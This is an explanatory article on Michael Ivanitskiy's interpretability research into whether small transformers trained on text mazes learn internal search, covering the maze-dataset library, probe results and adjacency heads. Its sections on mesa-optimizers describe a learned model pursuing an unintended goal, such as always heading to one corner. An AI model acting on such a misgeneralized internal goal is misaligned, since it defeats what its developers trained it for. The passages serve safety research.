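# Michael Ivanitskiy's research on search in maze-solving transformers

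## Who is Michael Ivanitskiy, and why did he study transformers that solve mazes?

Michael Ivanitskiy is an applied mathematician who works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained neural networks carry out internally. From 2023 he led a group that trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to find routes through mazes. The group then looked inside the networks for search, which means comparing possible future steps before choosing the next one. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable system could learn to search for the wrong thing, and at the time they had little evidence on whether transformers learn to search.

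### Career

Ivanitskiy was a PhD student at the Colorado School of Mines. In March 2022 he described himself as a first-year student in applied mathematics, with earlier projects in game theory, computational neuroscience and machine learning. He was using ideas from the study of sleep to make reinforcement learning (training by reward) more robust and better aligned with human values. An internship at Conjecture, an AI safety company, led him to study transformers. There he worked under Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds on "finding search" in a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games.

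In 2023 he led a team on this question at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small teams around research proposals. That December, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) published the main findings in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. The group continued under the name UnSearch. Its 2024 proposal for a successor project, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, was again about internal search and goals, "and whether they exist at all". In October 2025, Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) described the group's maze-making software in *maze-dataset*, which still listed Mines as Ivanitskiy's affiliation.

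His later work is on language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, so that the model needs only a small share of them for any one input. They tested the split by switching off supposedly unneeded pieces in the combinations most likely to spoil the output. The split withstood short attacks reasonably well but failed under longer ones. Ivanitskiy, one of eight authors, worked on clustering, which groups the pieces into larger components. Lucius Bushnaq devised the first version of the algorithm, and Ivanitskiy developed it further and drafted the section on it. Their published analyses rarely use clustering, because the pieces usually made sense on their own. Bushnaq and colleagues list Ivanitskiy's affiliation as MATS, a programme that connects new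 researchers with mentors, where he was a fellow as of May 2026.

### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, the units of its input, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the maze models, each grid cell, such as (1,3), is a single token. To produce a route, the model predicts one cell, adds it to the end of the input, and then predicts the next.

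At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. At the start, this vector holds little more than the identity of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which give a weight to every earlier position and copy a weighted mixture of the information there to the current one. For example, at the position of a maze cell, a head might copy the names of neighbouring cells from earlier in the text.

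For each prediction, information in a transformer passes only from lower layers to higher ones, and each layer runs once. A model with six layers therefore has six rounds of computation before it outputs a token. A maze route can easily have more than six steps. To plan the whole of such a route before its first move, the model has to handle several steps at once.

### Search, heuristics and mesa-optimizers

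A heuristic is a learned shortcut that gives good answers without comparing possible futures. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), a progress post by the maze team, gives the example of a network that memorizes solutions to patterns that recur across mazes. The team also conceded that some of the mechanisms they had in mind fall between heuristic and search.

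A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that runs its own optimization process. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the idea, defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. That objective may not match the one used in training. Maze team member Can Rager gave the example of a network trained on mazes where the target is always in the top right corner. The network could learn to go to that corner, and every route it produced in training would be correct, but it would go to the wrong place if the target were moved.

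Heuristics can also go wrong under new conditions. But a network that relies on memorized patterns will often just produce nonsense when the patterns stop applying, whereas one that searches may stay capable but pursue a goal nobody intended. However, if the goal is a separate input to the search, researchers might be able to find it and swap it for another, which they call retargeting. On his project page, Ivanitskiy describes the aim of the maze work as "finding, understanding, and re-targeting the search process" inside transformers, and writes that he believes mechanistic interpretability is the key to building safer systems.

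NicholasKees and janus (2022), who worked with Ivanitskiy at Conjecture, explained in *Searching for Search* why it is hard to tell whether a network searches. Textbook search algorithms generate candidate solutions, score them and refine them, but people often search differently. A strong chess player sees a familiar group of pawns as one unit, and someone planning a long journey knows, before choosing a destination, that they will need a flight. A network might search in a similarly compressed way. A researcher who looked inside it for half-finished routes would then find none and wrongly conclude that it does not search.

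NicholasKees and janus saw reasons both for and against transformers learning to search. A short program that looks ahead can replace a thick book of chess openings, and training may favour the shorter description. But search takes computation, and the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence. The network also has to learn a separate copy of any routine the search repeats, such as scoring a position, for each layer that applies it. They allowed that transformers might be nothing more than "a giant bag of heuristics".

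Their warning about method applies to all of the maze team's later work. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact from a network's internal vectors. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, and even a probe that detects the right fact doesn't show whether the network uses it. Changing the vector and observing the network's behaviour is a better test, although this can easily disturb other things too.

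### The proposal

Ivanitskiy wrote his undated project proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, before the camp, and called the project primarily an extension of the Conjecture work. He wrote that finding search in the chess model had proved more ambitious than the team expected, and that it was "not really clear what it means" to find search. Mazes were simpler to study because their solutions are known and training data is easy to generate, but solving them still seems to require looking ahead. The basic experiment was to give a transformer a list of a maze's open connections, a start and a target, train it to write out the best path, and then look inside to see how it did so. He wanted to know whether it would learn something like Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, or "something weird in a latent space". He knew of no straightforward method for interpretability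 research beyond trying things and seeing what works.

The model writes its path one cell at a time. Ivanitskiy's most interesting claim in the proposal is that if two exits from the start both look plausible, and the model reliably takes the correct one, it must "in some sense" have solved the entire maze by that point. The argument has some force for the mazes the team mainly used, because they contain no loops. Exactly one route joins any two cells, so after a wrong turn the model can't reach the end unless it doubles back.

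The six-by-six sample maze in tilmanr and colleagues' post illustrates this. The route from (0,0) to (3,2) takes 23 steps, although it would take only five without walls. The start has two exits, and one of them, (1,0), is a dead end a single cell long. A model could rule it out by detecting that the cell occurs only once in the list of connections and is not the target. It could then get the first step right without working out any of the other 22.

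Farther along, crude shortcuts such as "step towards the target" begin to fail. At (2,1), the correct move leads away from the target, while the wrong one leads to a cell right beside it but separated from it by a wall. But no wrong turn along this route goes more than four steps deep, so a model that could follow each side branch for four steps would make every choice correctly without representing the full route. Whether that counts as a short search or a good heuristic is partly a matter of definition.

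So a correct first step is weak evidence in an easy maze and better evidence when the wrong branches are long. Reliably completing whole routes is stronger evidence. This route has four forks, each with two ways forward, so a solver that obeys the walls, never turns back and guesses at each fork succeeds one time in sixteen. A heuristic that is right nine times in ten at each fork would succeed about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), which looks competent but is far from reliable.

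Even perfect accuracy would not show which method the model used. One can solve a loop-free maze by repeatedly deleting dead ends other than the start and the target until only the route remains, without ever comparing possible paths. The maze team listed this procedure among the things their transformer might do, since other researchers had found something like it in a different type of network trained on pictures of mazes. Ivanitskiy's argument shows that a consistently successful model has computed a good deal about the maze before it moves, but not that it searched. UnSearch, the 2024 successor proposal, went further than the argument allows by stating a belief that solving mazes robustly requires some kind of internal search.

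Several of the planned experiments dealt with goals directly. In one, each cell of a maze or other graph is labeled with a value drawn from some distribution, and the experimenters choose a set of target values without telling the model what they are. The model sees the labels, the connections between cells, a starting cell and the best path to the nearest cell whose label is in the set. Once it has learned to head for the right cells, the experimenters change the distribution of labels and watch where it goes.

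Suppose the labels in training are numbers from 0 to 10 and the secret set is everything above 5. A model that learned "above 5" and one that learned "between 5 and 10" would behave identically in training, but differently in a maze with labels up to 20. This would be a small, measurable version of the mismatch that worries people about mesa-optimizers. But because the training data here fits both rules, the experiment would show more about how the model generalizes from ambiguous data than about whether it departs from a clear instruction.

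In one variation, the prompt would contain several solved examples that follow a different target set, to test whether the model keeps its trained goal, adopts the new one or mixes the two. Another would add a set of forbidden cells and test how reliably the model avoids them, including after prompts whose example paths cross those cells. Ivanitskiy also wanted to vary the size of models and mazes, hoping to detect when search emerges from the training loss alone.

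Ivanitskiy did not expect the best case, which was to understand search fully enough to build a searching transformer by hand. He wrote that if transformers were somehow incapable of search, that would be "really good news", since it "buys us a bit of time". His reasoning holds if the premise is true, but a few small maze models could hardly establish that transformers can't search. The limit on consecutive steps also applies only to a single prediction, and a model that writes out intermediate steps runs through its layers again for each token.

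Ivanitskiy judged that the project posed no greater risk of speeding up AI development than other interpretability research. He acknowledged that understanding a network's internals can cut training time or suggest better designs, but he thought a small project would add little compared with the work already going into making models more capable.

### What the team expected in May 2023

By 7 May 2023, the team had a training setup and a list of hypotheses. Before reporting any results, tilmanr and colleagues published both and invited readers to predict the findings. Some hypotheses were about parts of the network, such as attention heads that link neighbouring cells. Others were about the whole procedure. For example, the model might build several paths in parallel and keep the shortest, or it might represent cells it had not yet visited. The team planned to probe for representations of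 those cells and, in the long run, to change the model's goal, if it had one, by altering its internals.

They described three possible outcomes. The model might memorize every maze, which they thought relatively uninteresting for alignment and would try to avoid by adjusting the training. It might learn heuristics without searching, which would still be worth studying because the heuristics could rely on an internal representation of the maze. Or it might learn to search, which they most hoped to find and explain. Even then, they expected it to search over heuristics, using units larger than single cells. They also called it "fairly plausible" that the models would learn no systematic search, and noted that small models may lack the capacity for it. To tell the outcomes apart, they planned to vary the mazes, using other sizes, loops, and open fields without walls, because they expected search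 to handle these changes better than memorized shortcuts would.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, raised the first objection. The original post had described a system identifying alternative objectives that were at least as "rewarding" in reaching the "desired" outcome. Turner asked which system this was, whether the network represented these objectives internally, and who was doing the desiring. Rager agreed that the wording was unclear, and the team rewrote the paragraph. He explained that they had meant a network can reach the same training loss by learning something that fails to generalize, and he gave the example of the top right corner. This makes the claim testable, but it doesn't settle whether the network represents an objective internally, because a network that always drifts to one corner may do so without representing a goal.

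A later commenter, megasilverfist, raised a problem with the training mazes. The team wanted a model that finds shortest paths, but in a maze without loops, any path that avoids backtracking is the shortest. The training data therefore never include a longer alternative to reject, and a model could score perfectly by learning to find a path without learning to compare lengths. The commenter expected such a model to do worse at finding the shortest route in other kinds of maze, and thought that a seemingly harmless choice of maze generator would be enough to cause this.

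## How does the maze-dataset library make mazes and turn them into text?

Experiments can settle the commenter's objection about loop-free mazes if a researcher can change one property of the mazes and keep the rest fixed. The maze team's Python library, maze-dataset, which they wrote for their own experiments, allows this. In *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) presented it as a tool for studying distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is given later. Mazes suit this because there are many ways to generate them, so the shift can be slight or drastic.

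maze-dataset stores each maze as a graph of cells and connections. It can convert the graph to an image, a character drawing or text, while most older packages produced only pictures. A researcher can therefore give the same maze to an image network and to a transformer.

### Generating a maze

The library's standard generator is randomized depth-first search. (This is a way of building a maze, and has nothing to do with whether a model searches when it solves one.) The source code, in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* module, works roughly as follows:

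1. Pick a random cell, mark it as visited and put it on a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the newest item.
2. Take the top cell off the stack. If it has unvisited neighbours, put it back, open a passage to one of them at random, mark that neighbour as visited and place it on top.
3. Repeat until the stack is empty.

Each new passage leads to an unvisited cell, so no passage can close a loop. The resulting maze is a tree, with exactly one route between any two cells and one fewer connection than cells. The program keeps extending from the newest cell and backs up only when that cell has no unvisited neighbors, which produces long, winding corridors.

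In the "forkless" variant, the program never puts a cell back on the stack, so it carves a single corridor and stops at the first dead end, often leaving part of the grid unused. The library picks the origin and target at random from the connected cells, so the origin usually lies partway along the corridor. A solver must then choose between two directions at the first step, and every later step is forced. To choose correctly and reliably, it must determine which side the target is on, however far away the target is. Forkless mazes are therefore a cleaner test of Ivanitskiy's argument about the first step than mazes whose wrong turns end after a cell or two.

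In percolation, the program instead opens each possible connection independently with probability *p*, which can create loops but can also cut cells off. To get loops without losing cells, the library combines the two methods by building a depth-first maze and then opening each remaining wall with probability *p*. Since the depth-first maze already connects every pair of cells, any extra opening creates a loop. This is the setting needed to address the commenter's objection.

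Three other generators also produce trees, so a researcher can change the style of the corridors while keeping exactly one route between each pair of cells. Wilson's algorithm uses random walks, erasing any loops they make, and is equally likely to produce any possible loop-free maze. Kruskal's algorithm goes through all possible connections in random order and opens one only if it joins two cells that are not yet linked. Recursive division starts from an open grid and adds walls, leaving one gap in each. The library also has a function named after Prim's algorithm, but it is marked "broken!" in the code and comes with a warning to users.

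Speed rarely limits the choice of algorithm. In the 2025 benchmarks by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, depth-first search took 2.8 milliseconds per maze on grids up to 10 cells wide, so generating 100,000 mazes of that size takes less than five minutes. On grids wider than 32 cells, depth-first search took about 132 milliseconds per maze and Wilson's algorithm took about four seconds.

### Filters and stored settings

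After generating a dataset, a user can filter it by minimum path length or by minimum lattice distance between origin and target. Other filters remove exact duplicates or mazes that closely resemble one another. Ivanitskiy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that exact duplicates hardly ever occur, even in large datasets. That can't be true for the smallest grids, because only 192 loop-free mazes exist on a 3×3 grid, compared with more than 500 million on a 5×5 grid. On a tiny grid, the test set may well include mazes the model was trained on.

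The library saves the generator and its settings in the same file as the mazes. Researchers testing distribution shift need this record to know exactly what changed between training and test. A fixed random seed makes a dataset reproducible. The dataset's name also describes its contents. For example, *demo-g6-n10K-a_dfs-h8186*, from maze-dataset's *demo dataset* notebook, refers to 10,000 depth-first mazes on a 6×6 grid and ends with a short code computed from the full configuration. If a user requests a configuration that is already on disk, the library can use this code to find and load the dataset.

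### One maze, three ways

The 2025 paper illustrates the formats with a 5×5 maze. In the drawing below, # marks a wall, S the origin, E the target and x the route.

```
###########
#    xxx# #
# ###x#x# #
#   #x#S  #
#####x#####
#xxxxx#Exx#
#x### ###x#
#x#     #x#
#x#######x#
#xxxxxxxxx#
###########
```

Cells are numbered by row and column from zero, starting at the top left. The origin is (1,3) and the target is (2,3), directly below it. A wall separates them, so the path length is 15 even though their lattice distance is one. The correct first step goes up, away from the target. The other exit from the origin leads to a dead end two cells long.

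The text version begins with the adjacency list. The maze has 25 cells and 24 connections, and each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a double-headed arrow, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The origin, the target and the path follow these 96 tokens, and special tokens mark where each part starts and ends. The whole sequence has 122 tokens. To test a trained model, a researcher supplies the first 105, ending with the marker that opens the path, and the model has to write the rest.

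Internally the library uses neither of these formats. It stores an array *A* of zeros and ones, with shape 2 × rows × columns. The entry *A*[0,*i*,*j*] is 1 if a passage leads down from cell (*i*,*j*), and *A*[1,*i*,*j*] is 1 if a passage leads right. For this maze the array is:

```
A[0] (down)      A[1] (right)
1 0 1 1 1        1 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0        1 0 0 1 0
1 0 1 0 1        1 1 0 1 0
1 0 0 0 1        0 1 1 0 0
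0 0 0 0 0        1 1 1 1 0
```

Here *A*[0,1,3] = 0 marks the wall between origin and target, and *A*[0,2,4] = 1 marks the open passage from (2,4) down to (3,4), which the route follows near its end. The bottom row of the first block and the last column of the second are always zero, because nothing lies beyond the edge. To check whether a passage leads up from a cell, the program reads the "down" entry of the cell above. The array needs 50 entries for this maze, whereas a full table of connections between cells would need 625.

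### Why the text format matters

The single token for (1,3) doesn't indicate that the cell is next to (2,3), so a transformer has to learn the layout of the grid from examples. The library also shuffles the adjacency list, which scatters each cell's connections. The three connections of (2,2), for example, are 13th, 19th and 22nd in the list. A model has to combine these connections before it can use the maze as a map.

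Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that transformers can be quite sensitive to input format and may even carry out reasoning steps at delimiter tokens, such as the semicolons here. A result found with one format might therefore depend on its punctuation. To let researchers check this, the library offers 19 settings for its text output, which combine into more than 5.8 million possible tokenizers (schemes for turning a maze into tokens). One option writes each cell as two tokens, a row number and a column number, which gives the model some of the geometry it would otherwise have to learn. Researchers can change one setting at a time and see whether a result still holds.

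### Recurrent networks on larger and looped mazes

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024), which Ivanitskiy co-authored, is one of the most thorough uses of the library. It examines two networks from earlier work that take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the route. Both apply the same block of computation repeatedly, so they can run for more steps on a harder maze. DT-Net, a recurrent network, runs for a chosen number of steps, while the output of PI-Net, an implicit network, is defined by the point where further steps change nothing. Both were trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes of 9×9 pixels, equivalent to 5×5 cells, in which the start was always a dead end.

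Earlier tests had varied only the size of the maze. DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99 pixels when it ran for 3,000 steps, and PI-Net's accuracy dropped only beyond 59×59. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have more than one exit, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Adding loops lowered both networks' accuracy much more, and running them for more steps did not help.

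When DT-Net gets a looped maze wrong, it tends to leave the whole loop in its answer, as would dead-end filling, a procedure that only deletes dead ends. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and degrees of looping, and DT-Net's output matched it 98.8% of the time. A match on a loop-free maze is weak evidence that DT-Net uses this procedure, because any good solver will give the one correct answer. The looped mazes are more informative because the network and the procedure make the same mistakes on them. However, DT-Net has trouble when the start has several exits, and dead-end filling does not. Knutson and colleagues concluded that DT-Net had learned the procedure only approximately.

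This supports the worry about loop-free training data, at least for networks of this kind. Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops. When they opened each leftover wall with a probability of just 1%, about one training maze in seven had a loop, and overall accuracy rose sharply. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any procedure the researchers could identify.

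### Language models on text mazes

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the library to test four general-purpose language models: DeepSeek-Chat, Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They generated 50 mazes at each size from 5×5 to 9×9, using depth-first search plus percolation with *p* = 0.2, and placed the start and goal in opposite corners. They gave each model every maze both as an adjacency list and as a grid of characters.

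When told to reason step by step, Gemini solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes from the adjacency list but only 34% from the character grid. On 9×9 mazes, it solved 42% from the list and 14% from the grid. Claude and DeepSeek showed a similar gap, while GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both formats. Claude solved 78% of the 5×5 adjacency-list mazes when told to reason first, and none without that instruction. Li and colleagues concluded that the models rely on tricks tied to a particular format and lack a robust internal model of space.

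The scoring weakens this conclusion. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one stored solution, but these mazes contain loops, so two routes can tie for shortest. The library's solver may return either one, so some correct answers may have counted as wrong. The grid scores are also suspiciously uniform. At 7×7, Gemini and GPT-5-mini both scored 16%, with or without step-by-step reasoning, although their scores on adjacency lists were far apart. The grid task or its scoring, rather than the models' ability, may have limited these scores.

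In a side experiment, Li and colleagues trained T5, an older language model, on 8,000 of the library's 5×5 mazes. The model solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9% of 9×9 mazes, so unlike DT-Net, it generalized poorly to larger mazes.

Newer models do much better, though the later studies use other mazes. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, accepted any shortest route and found that GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes shown as images, in sizes up to 13×13. It solved four of ten 20×20 mazes, and the limit on output length cut off two attempts. Format still mattered, but here a character grid helped. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes as images and 90 as text grids. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) traced most of the extra difficulty of images to grid indexing, or working out the row and column of each cell.

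In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest recent test, which used 30×30 text mazes. In April 2026, none of the three leading models they tried solved any of 200 mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 26% of 50, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%. Their most common error was a valid route that was longer than necessary. Counting those routes, the two best models reached the goal in more than half of the mazes. Davis and colleagues also built a network of 1.8 million parameters that alternates learned deduction with explicit search. After training on such mazes, it solved 99.8%.

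## What did the 2023 paper find inside the networks?

The team's own transformers were tiny beside these language models, and they learned from nothing but mazes in the library's text format. The 2023 paper concentrates on two of them. One, nicknamed "hallway", has about 1.2 million parameters in six layers. The team trained it on three million forkless mazes, so it learned only to follow corridors. The other, "jirpy", has about 9.6 million parameters in twelve layers and learned from five million more varied mazes with forks. (An appendix table swaps the two parameter counts. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which gives 9.4 million for jirpy, whose vectors are 256 numbers wide, and 1.2 million for hallway, whose vectors are 128 wide.)

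### How well the two models solve mazes

The team tested each model by having it write complete routes, or rollouts, for 256 mazes of each type. In the table, a "valid" route uses only open connections. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model only had to choose the first step away from the origin.

| 6×6 mazes | Model | Exactly correct | Valid | Reaches target | First step correct |
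|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkless | hallway | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Forkless | jirpy | 38.7% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Depth-first | hallway | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 67.2% |
| Depth-first | jirpy | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| Depth-first with loops | hallway | 24.2% | 49.6% | 92.6% | 66.4% |
| Depth-first with loops | jirpy | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 84.4% |

On ordinary depth-first mazes, jirpy is clearly the better solver, although hallway reaches the target almost as often. The software doesn't prevent illegal steps, and hallway reaches many targets by passing through walls. Jirpy does this too when it fails. It gets 17.6% of these mazes wrong. In at least 15.2% of all the mazes it reaches the target by an invalid route, and it rarely stops in a dead end.

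On 7×7 mazes the pattern is more extreme. Jirpy's training mazes filled at most a 6×6 part of the grid, and on full 7×7 mazes, with or without loops, fewer than 30% of its routes are exactly correct. It still reaches the target in 98.4% of them. The team had been interested in this kind of failure from the start. In May 2023 tilmanr and colleagues pointed out that their models learn not to cross walls only from examples, much as language models learn grammar, and they wanted to know which changes in the data would make a model ignore such a constraint. A slightly larger maze turned out to be enough. The scores don't show whether jirpy stops respecting walls it has read correctly or fails to read them in the longer prompt. (A loop-free 7×7 maze takes 192 tokens to describe, against 140 for a 6×6 one.)

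Ivanitskiy argues that a model which reliably takes the correct exit must already have solved the maze in some sense. In depth-first mazes, jirpy takes the correct first step 86.7% of the time and completes the whole route correctly 82.4% of the time, so when the first step is right, the rest is right in roughly 95% of cases. Most failures therefore begin with a wrong first step, as one would expect if the model has to work out much of the route before it moves.

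Neither model does well on forkless mazes, which are the cleaner test of this argument. In a corridor of 20 cells with the origin in a random place, guessing gives the correct first step 55% of the time. Hallway, which trained on this type of maze, scores 71.5%, and jirpy scores 66.4%. Jirpy does worse on corridors than on mazes with forks, which is odd because corridors would be easy for a general maze-solving method. This may be because corridors have fewer connections and so produce shorter prompts. In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster on the same work, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues mention later models that encode relative positions in the text and perform much better on mazes longer or shorter than those in training.

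The results on looped mazes are relevant to megasilverfist's concern that a model might learn to find a path but not the shortest one. Jirpy reaches the target by a valid route that differs from the stored solution in 16.4% of looped mazes, compared with at most 1.6% of mazes without loops. Some of these routes may be the same length as the stored one, so the share of needlessly long routes is probably lower.

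### Nearby cells get similar vectors

The team first looked for spatial structure in the embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer has run. These vectors are random at the start of training. After training, the team compared the distance between the vectors of each pair of cells with the lattice distance, the number of steps between the cells ignoring walls. The two were correlated, so cells that are close together on the grid tend to have similar vectors.

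This is perhaps unsurprising, because every connection in the training text joins two neighbouring cells, but it does show that the models learned the layout of the grid from text alone. The embeddings are the same for every maze, so they can't hold information about where the walls are in a particular maze. In their May post, tilmanr and colleagues had cited models that jump over walls as a sign that the embeddings encode closeness. Jirpy's behaviour on 7×7 mazes fits that reading, since a model that represents the grid's geometry but fails to track the walls could still move toward the target.

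### A map of the maze at one token

The paper's main finding is about the token that marks the start of the path. This token is the same in every prompt, so its vector initially contains no information about the maze. Any information about the walls that it later contains must have come from earlier tokens through attention. The model starts writing the route right after this token, so it is a natural place to look for a plan or a map.

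The team trained linear probes on the residual stream at this position. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the probe predicts a wall. Each side of each cell has its own probe, for a total of 144 in a 6×6 maze, and their predictions form a drawing of the maze. The team repeated this at every layer.

In the best models, the probes were more than 90% accurate. Among models that solved mazes well and had such a map, probes were most accurate at layer 2 in four out of five and at layer 3 in the rest. In jirpy, accuracy peaked at layer 2 and then declined, so the map is clearest early in the model's twelve layers. In models that solved mazes poorly, the map often appeared later, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

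These percentages are less impressive than they look. The outer border always has walls, so the probes there can be right every time without using the vector, as the paper notes. A rough baseline, which is not the team's own, is 65%. A loop-free 6×6 maze has 35 connections, each joining two cells, so 70 of the 144 sides are open. Another 24 are on the border. Someone who guesses "wall" on the border and "open" everywhere else will therefore get 94 sides right without having seen the maze.

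An accuracy of 90% is far above that, so the vector contains a lot of information about the particular maze. But at exactly 90%, with a perfect border, about seven of the 60 possible connections inside the maze would be wrong, and a single mistake can open or block a route. The abstract describes the result as a faithful reconstruction of the entire maze. That fits the best cases, but the team's own drawings use separate colours for walls that the probes missed and walls that they wrongly added.

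A decodable map was also not necessary for good performance. The team trained many models with different settings, and some solved mazes well even though the probes could not recover the walls. The very best models did have a decodable map. Of the settings the team varied, only vector width and training length seemed related to performance, and the team considered these correlations too weak for strong conclusions.

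There are at least two ways to explain how a model could solve mazes well when the probes find no map. It might not use a map, and might instead, for instance, look up connections in the text whenever it needs them. Or it might have a map in a form that these probes can't read, perhaps spread over several tokens. A later study of Sudoku shows that the second explanation is realistic. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer that completes 97.5% of test puzzles, and probed it at the marker that follows the clues. Probes for the digit in each cell levelled off at 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a given row, column or 3×3 box contains a given digit were perfect. The model represents the board exactly, in a form organised around the rules of the puzzle, but with only the cell probes they might have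 concluded that its representation was imprecise.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also changed their model's vector along the directions their probes had found, so that it indicated that a digit was already present, and the model's preferred next move changed in 99% of cases. The maze team reported no such intervention in the 2023 paper. They had only the probes, and their poster lists whether the structures play a causal role as an open question. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that the earlier work had struggled to use its probes to change the models' behaviour. On the 2023 evidence, jirpy's map could therefore be a by-product of reading the prompt, and the model might never use the map to choose a step.

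### When the map appears

If the model does use the map, the map and the model's performance should develop together. To check this, the team trained new probes on versions of both models saved at different points in training. In jirpy, probe accuracy rose fastest when the model's performance improved most sharply. Hallway never developed a clear map.

Earlier research had linked "grokking", an abrupt improvement in a network's accuracy on new examples during training, to the formation of structured representations. The paper calls its result "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map plays a causal role. The version in the workshop proceedings, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), gives the result more prominence, stating in its abstract that the representations form at the same time as a sharp increase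 in generalization.

The timing is hard to interpret because a third change could produce both improvements. If jirpy became better at reading the adjacency list, for example, probes would find more information about the walls and the model would choose better steps, whether or not it used the vector that the team probed.

The comparison with hallway has a similar weakness, because hallway differs from jirpy in more than its task. It is an eighth the size, has half as many layers and was trained on fewer and less varied mazes. On the poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues conclude that world models do not form in transformers that only need to follow paths. This is a reasonable guess, since a model that follows a corridor needs only the connections of the current cell. Showing that the task makes the difference would require training two identical models, one on corridors and one on mazes with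 forks.

### From the map to the next step

The team also looked at how jirpy's prediction of the next cell develops from layer to layer. They used the Tuned Lens, a method that learns how to translate each layer's vectors into the form the final layer uses. The model's output step can then convert each translated vector into next-token probabilities, as though the model had stopped at that layer.

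Over 50 rollouts, the team added up the probability that each layer gave to cells with an open connection to the current one, and to cells next to it on the grid. After the first layer, the vector already contained much of the information about whether the next token would be a cell. Connected neighbours became relatively more likely after layer 2, where the probes work best, and this preference grew in later layers. This fits an account in which jirpy first builds a map and then uses it to rule out illegal steps. The paper suggests that certain attention heads may be responsible for the later stage.

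### Adjacency heads

In their May 2023 post, tilmanr and colleagues predicted two mechanisms for finding neighbours. The first was a "lattice-adjacency head", an attention head that, at a given cell, would attend to all the cells next to it on the grid, whether or not walls separated them. The second was a circuit that would account for walls by finding the current cell in the adjacency list and looking up the cell on the other side of each arrow. They thought this circuit would need at least two layers of attention, because an earlier layer would first have to record which cells were paired in the list.

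The team looked for such heads using direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the score of each possible next token. A transformer's final vector is the sum of everything its parts have added to the residual stream. To score a token, the model multiplies this vector, number by number, by an output vector for that token and adds up the products. The same calculation on a single head's output gives that head's contribution to the token's score. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the contributions of all the parts add up to the full score.

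Head 3 in layer 5, one of the heads that stood out, attends to cells one open step away from the current cell and raises their scores. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call heads of this kind adjacency heads. They had expected a head that used only the grid, but this one also takes account of the walls, so its behaviour is closer to what they had predicted for the whole circuit. This doesn't show that they found the circuit, because they did not determine how the head gets its information from earlier layers. In the proceedings version, they call the evidence for adjacency heads "preliminary" and write only that these heads "may play a role" in computing valid paths.

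Direct logit attribution can be misleading, as maze team member Can Rager helped to show the same year. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) examines a four-layer language model in which later heads erase about 90% of what one early head writes. By this method, the early head still appeared to help predict "bottom" after a phrase about looking "either on the top or on the". When the researchers fed that head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so the contribution could not have depended on the phrase. They recommend also replacing a component's activity while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output.

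This problem is probably small for head 3, because the head is in the last of hallway's six layers (numbered from zero) and little comes after it that could erase its output. However, the score alone doesn't show that the model needs the head. If other heads do the same job, removing this one would change nothing.

There is a larger gap in the evidence connecting the adjacency heads to the map. The team identified the heads in hallway, which has no clear linear map, but found the map in jirpy. The paper therefore has no example of an adjacency head that reads the map, and its suggestion that such heads explain the later layers of jirpy applies a finding from hallway to a different model.

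Hallway does not need a map. A cell in a corridor has at most two open neighbours, and the route has just come from one of them. A head that finds the open neighbours, combined with a rule against turning back, can therefore determine every step after the first. Consistent with this, hallway correctly predicts the next cell 97.3% of the time when given part of a correct route through a 6×6 forkless maze. At that rate, a 15-step route would still be free of mistakes only about two times in three.

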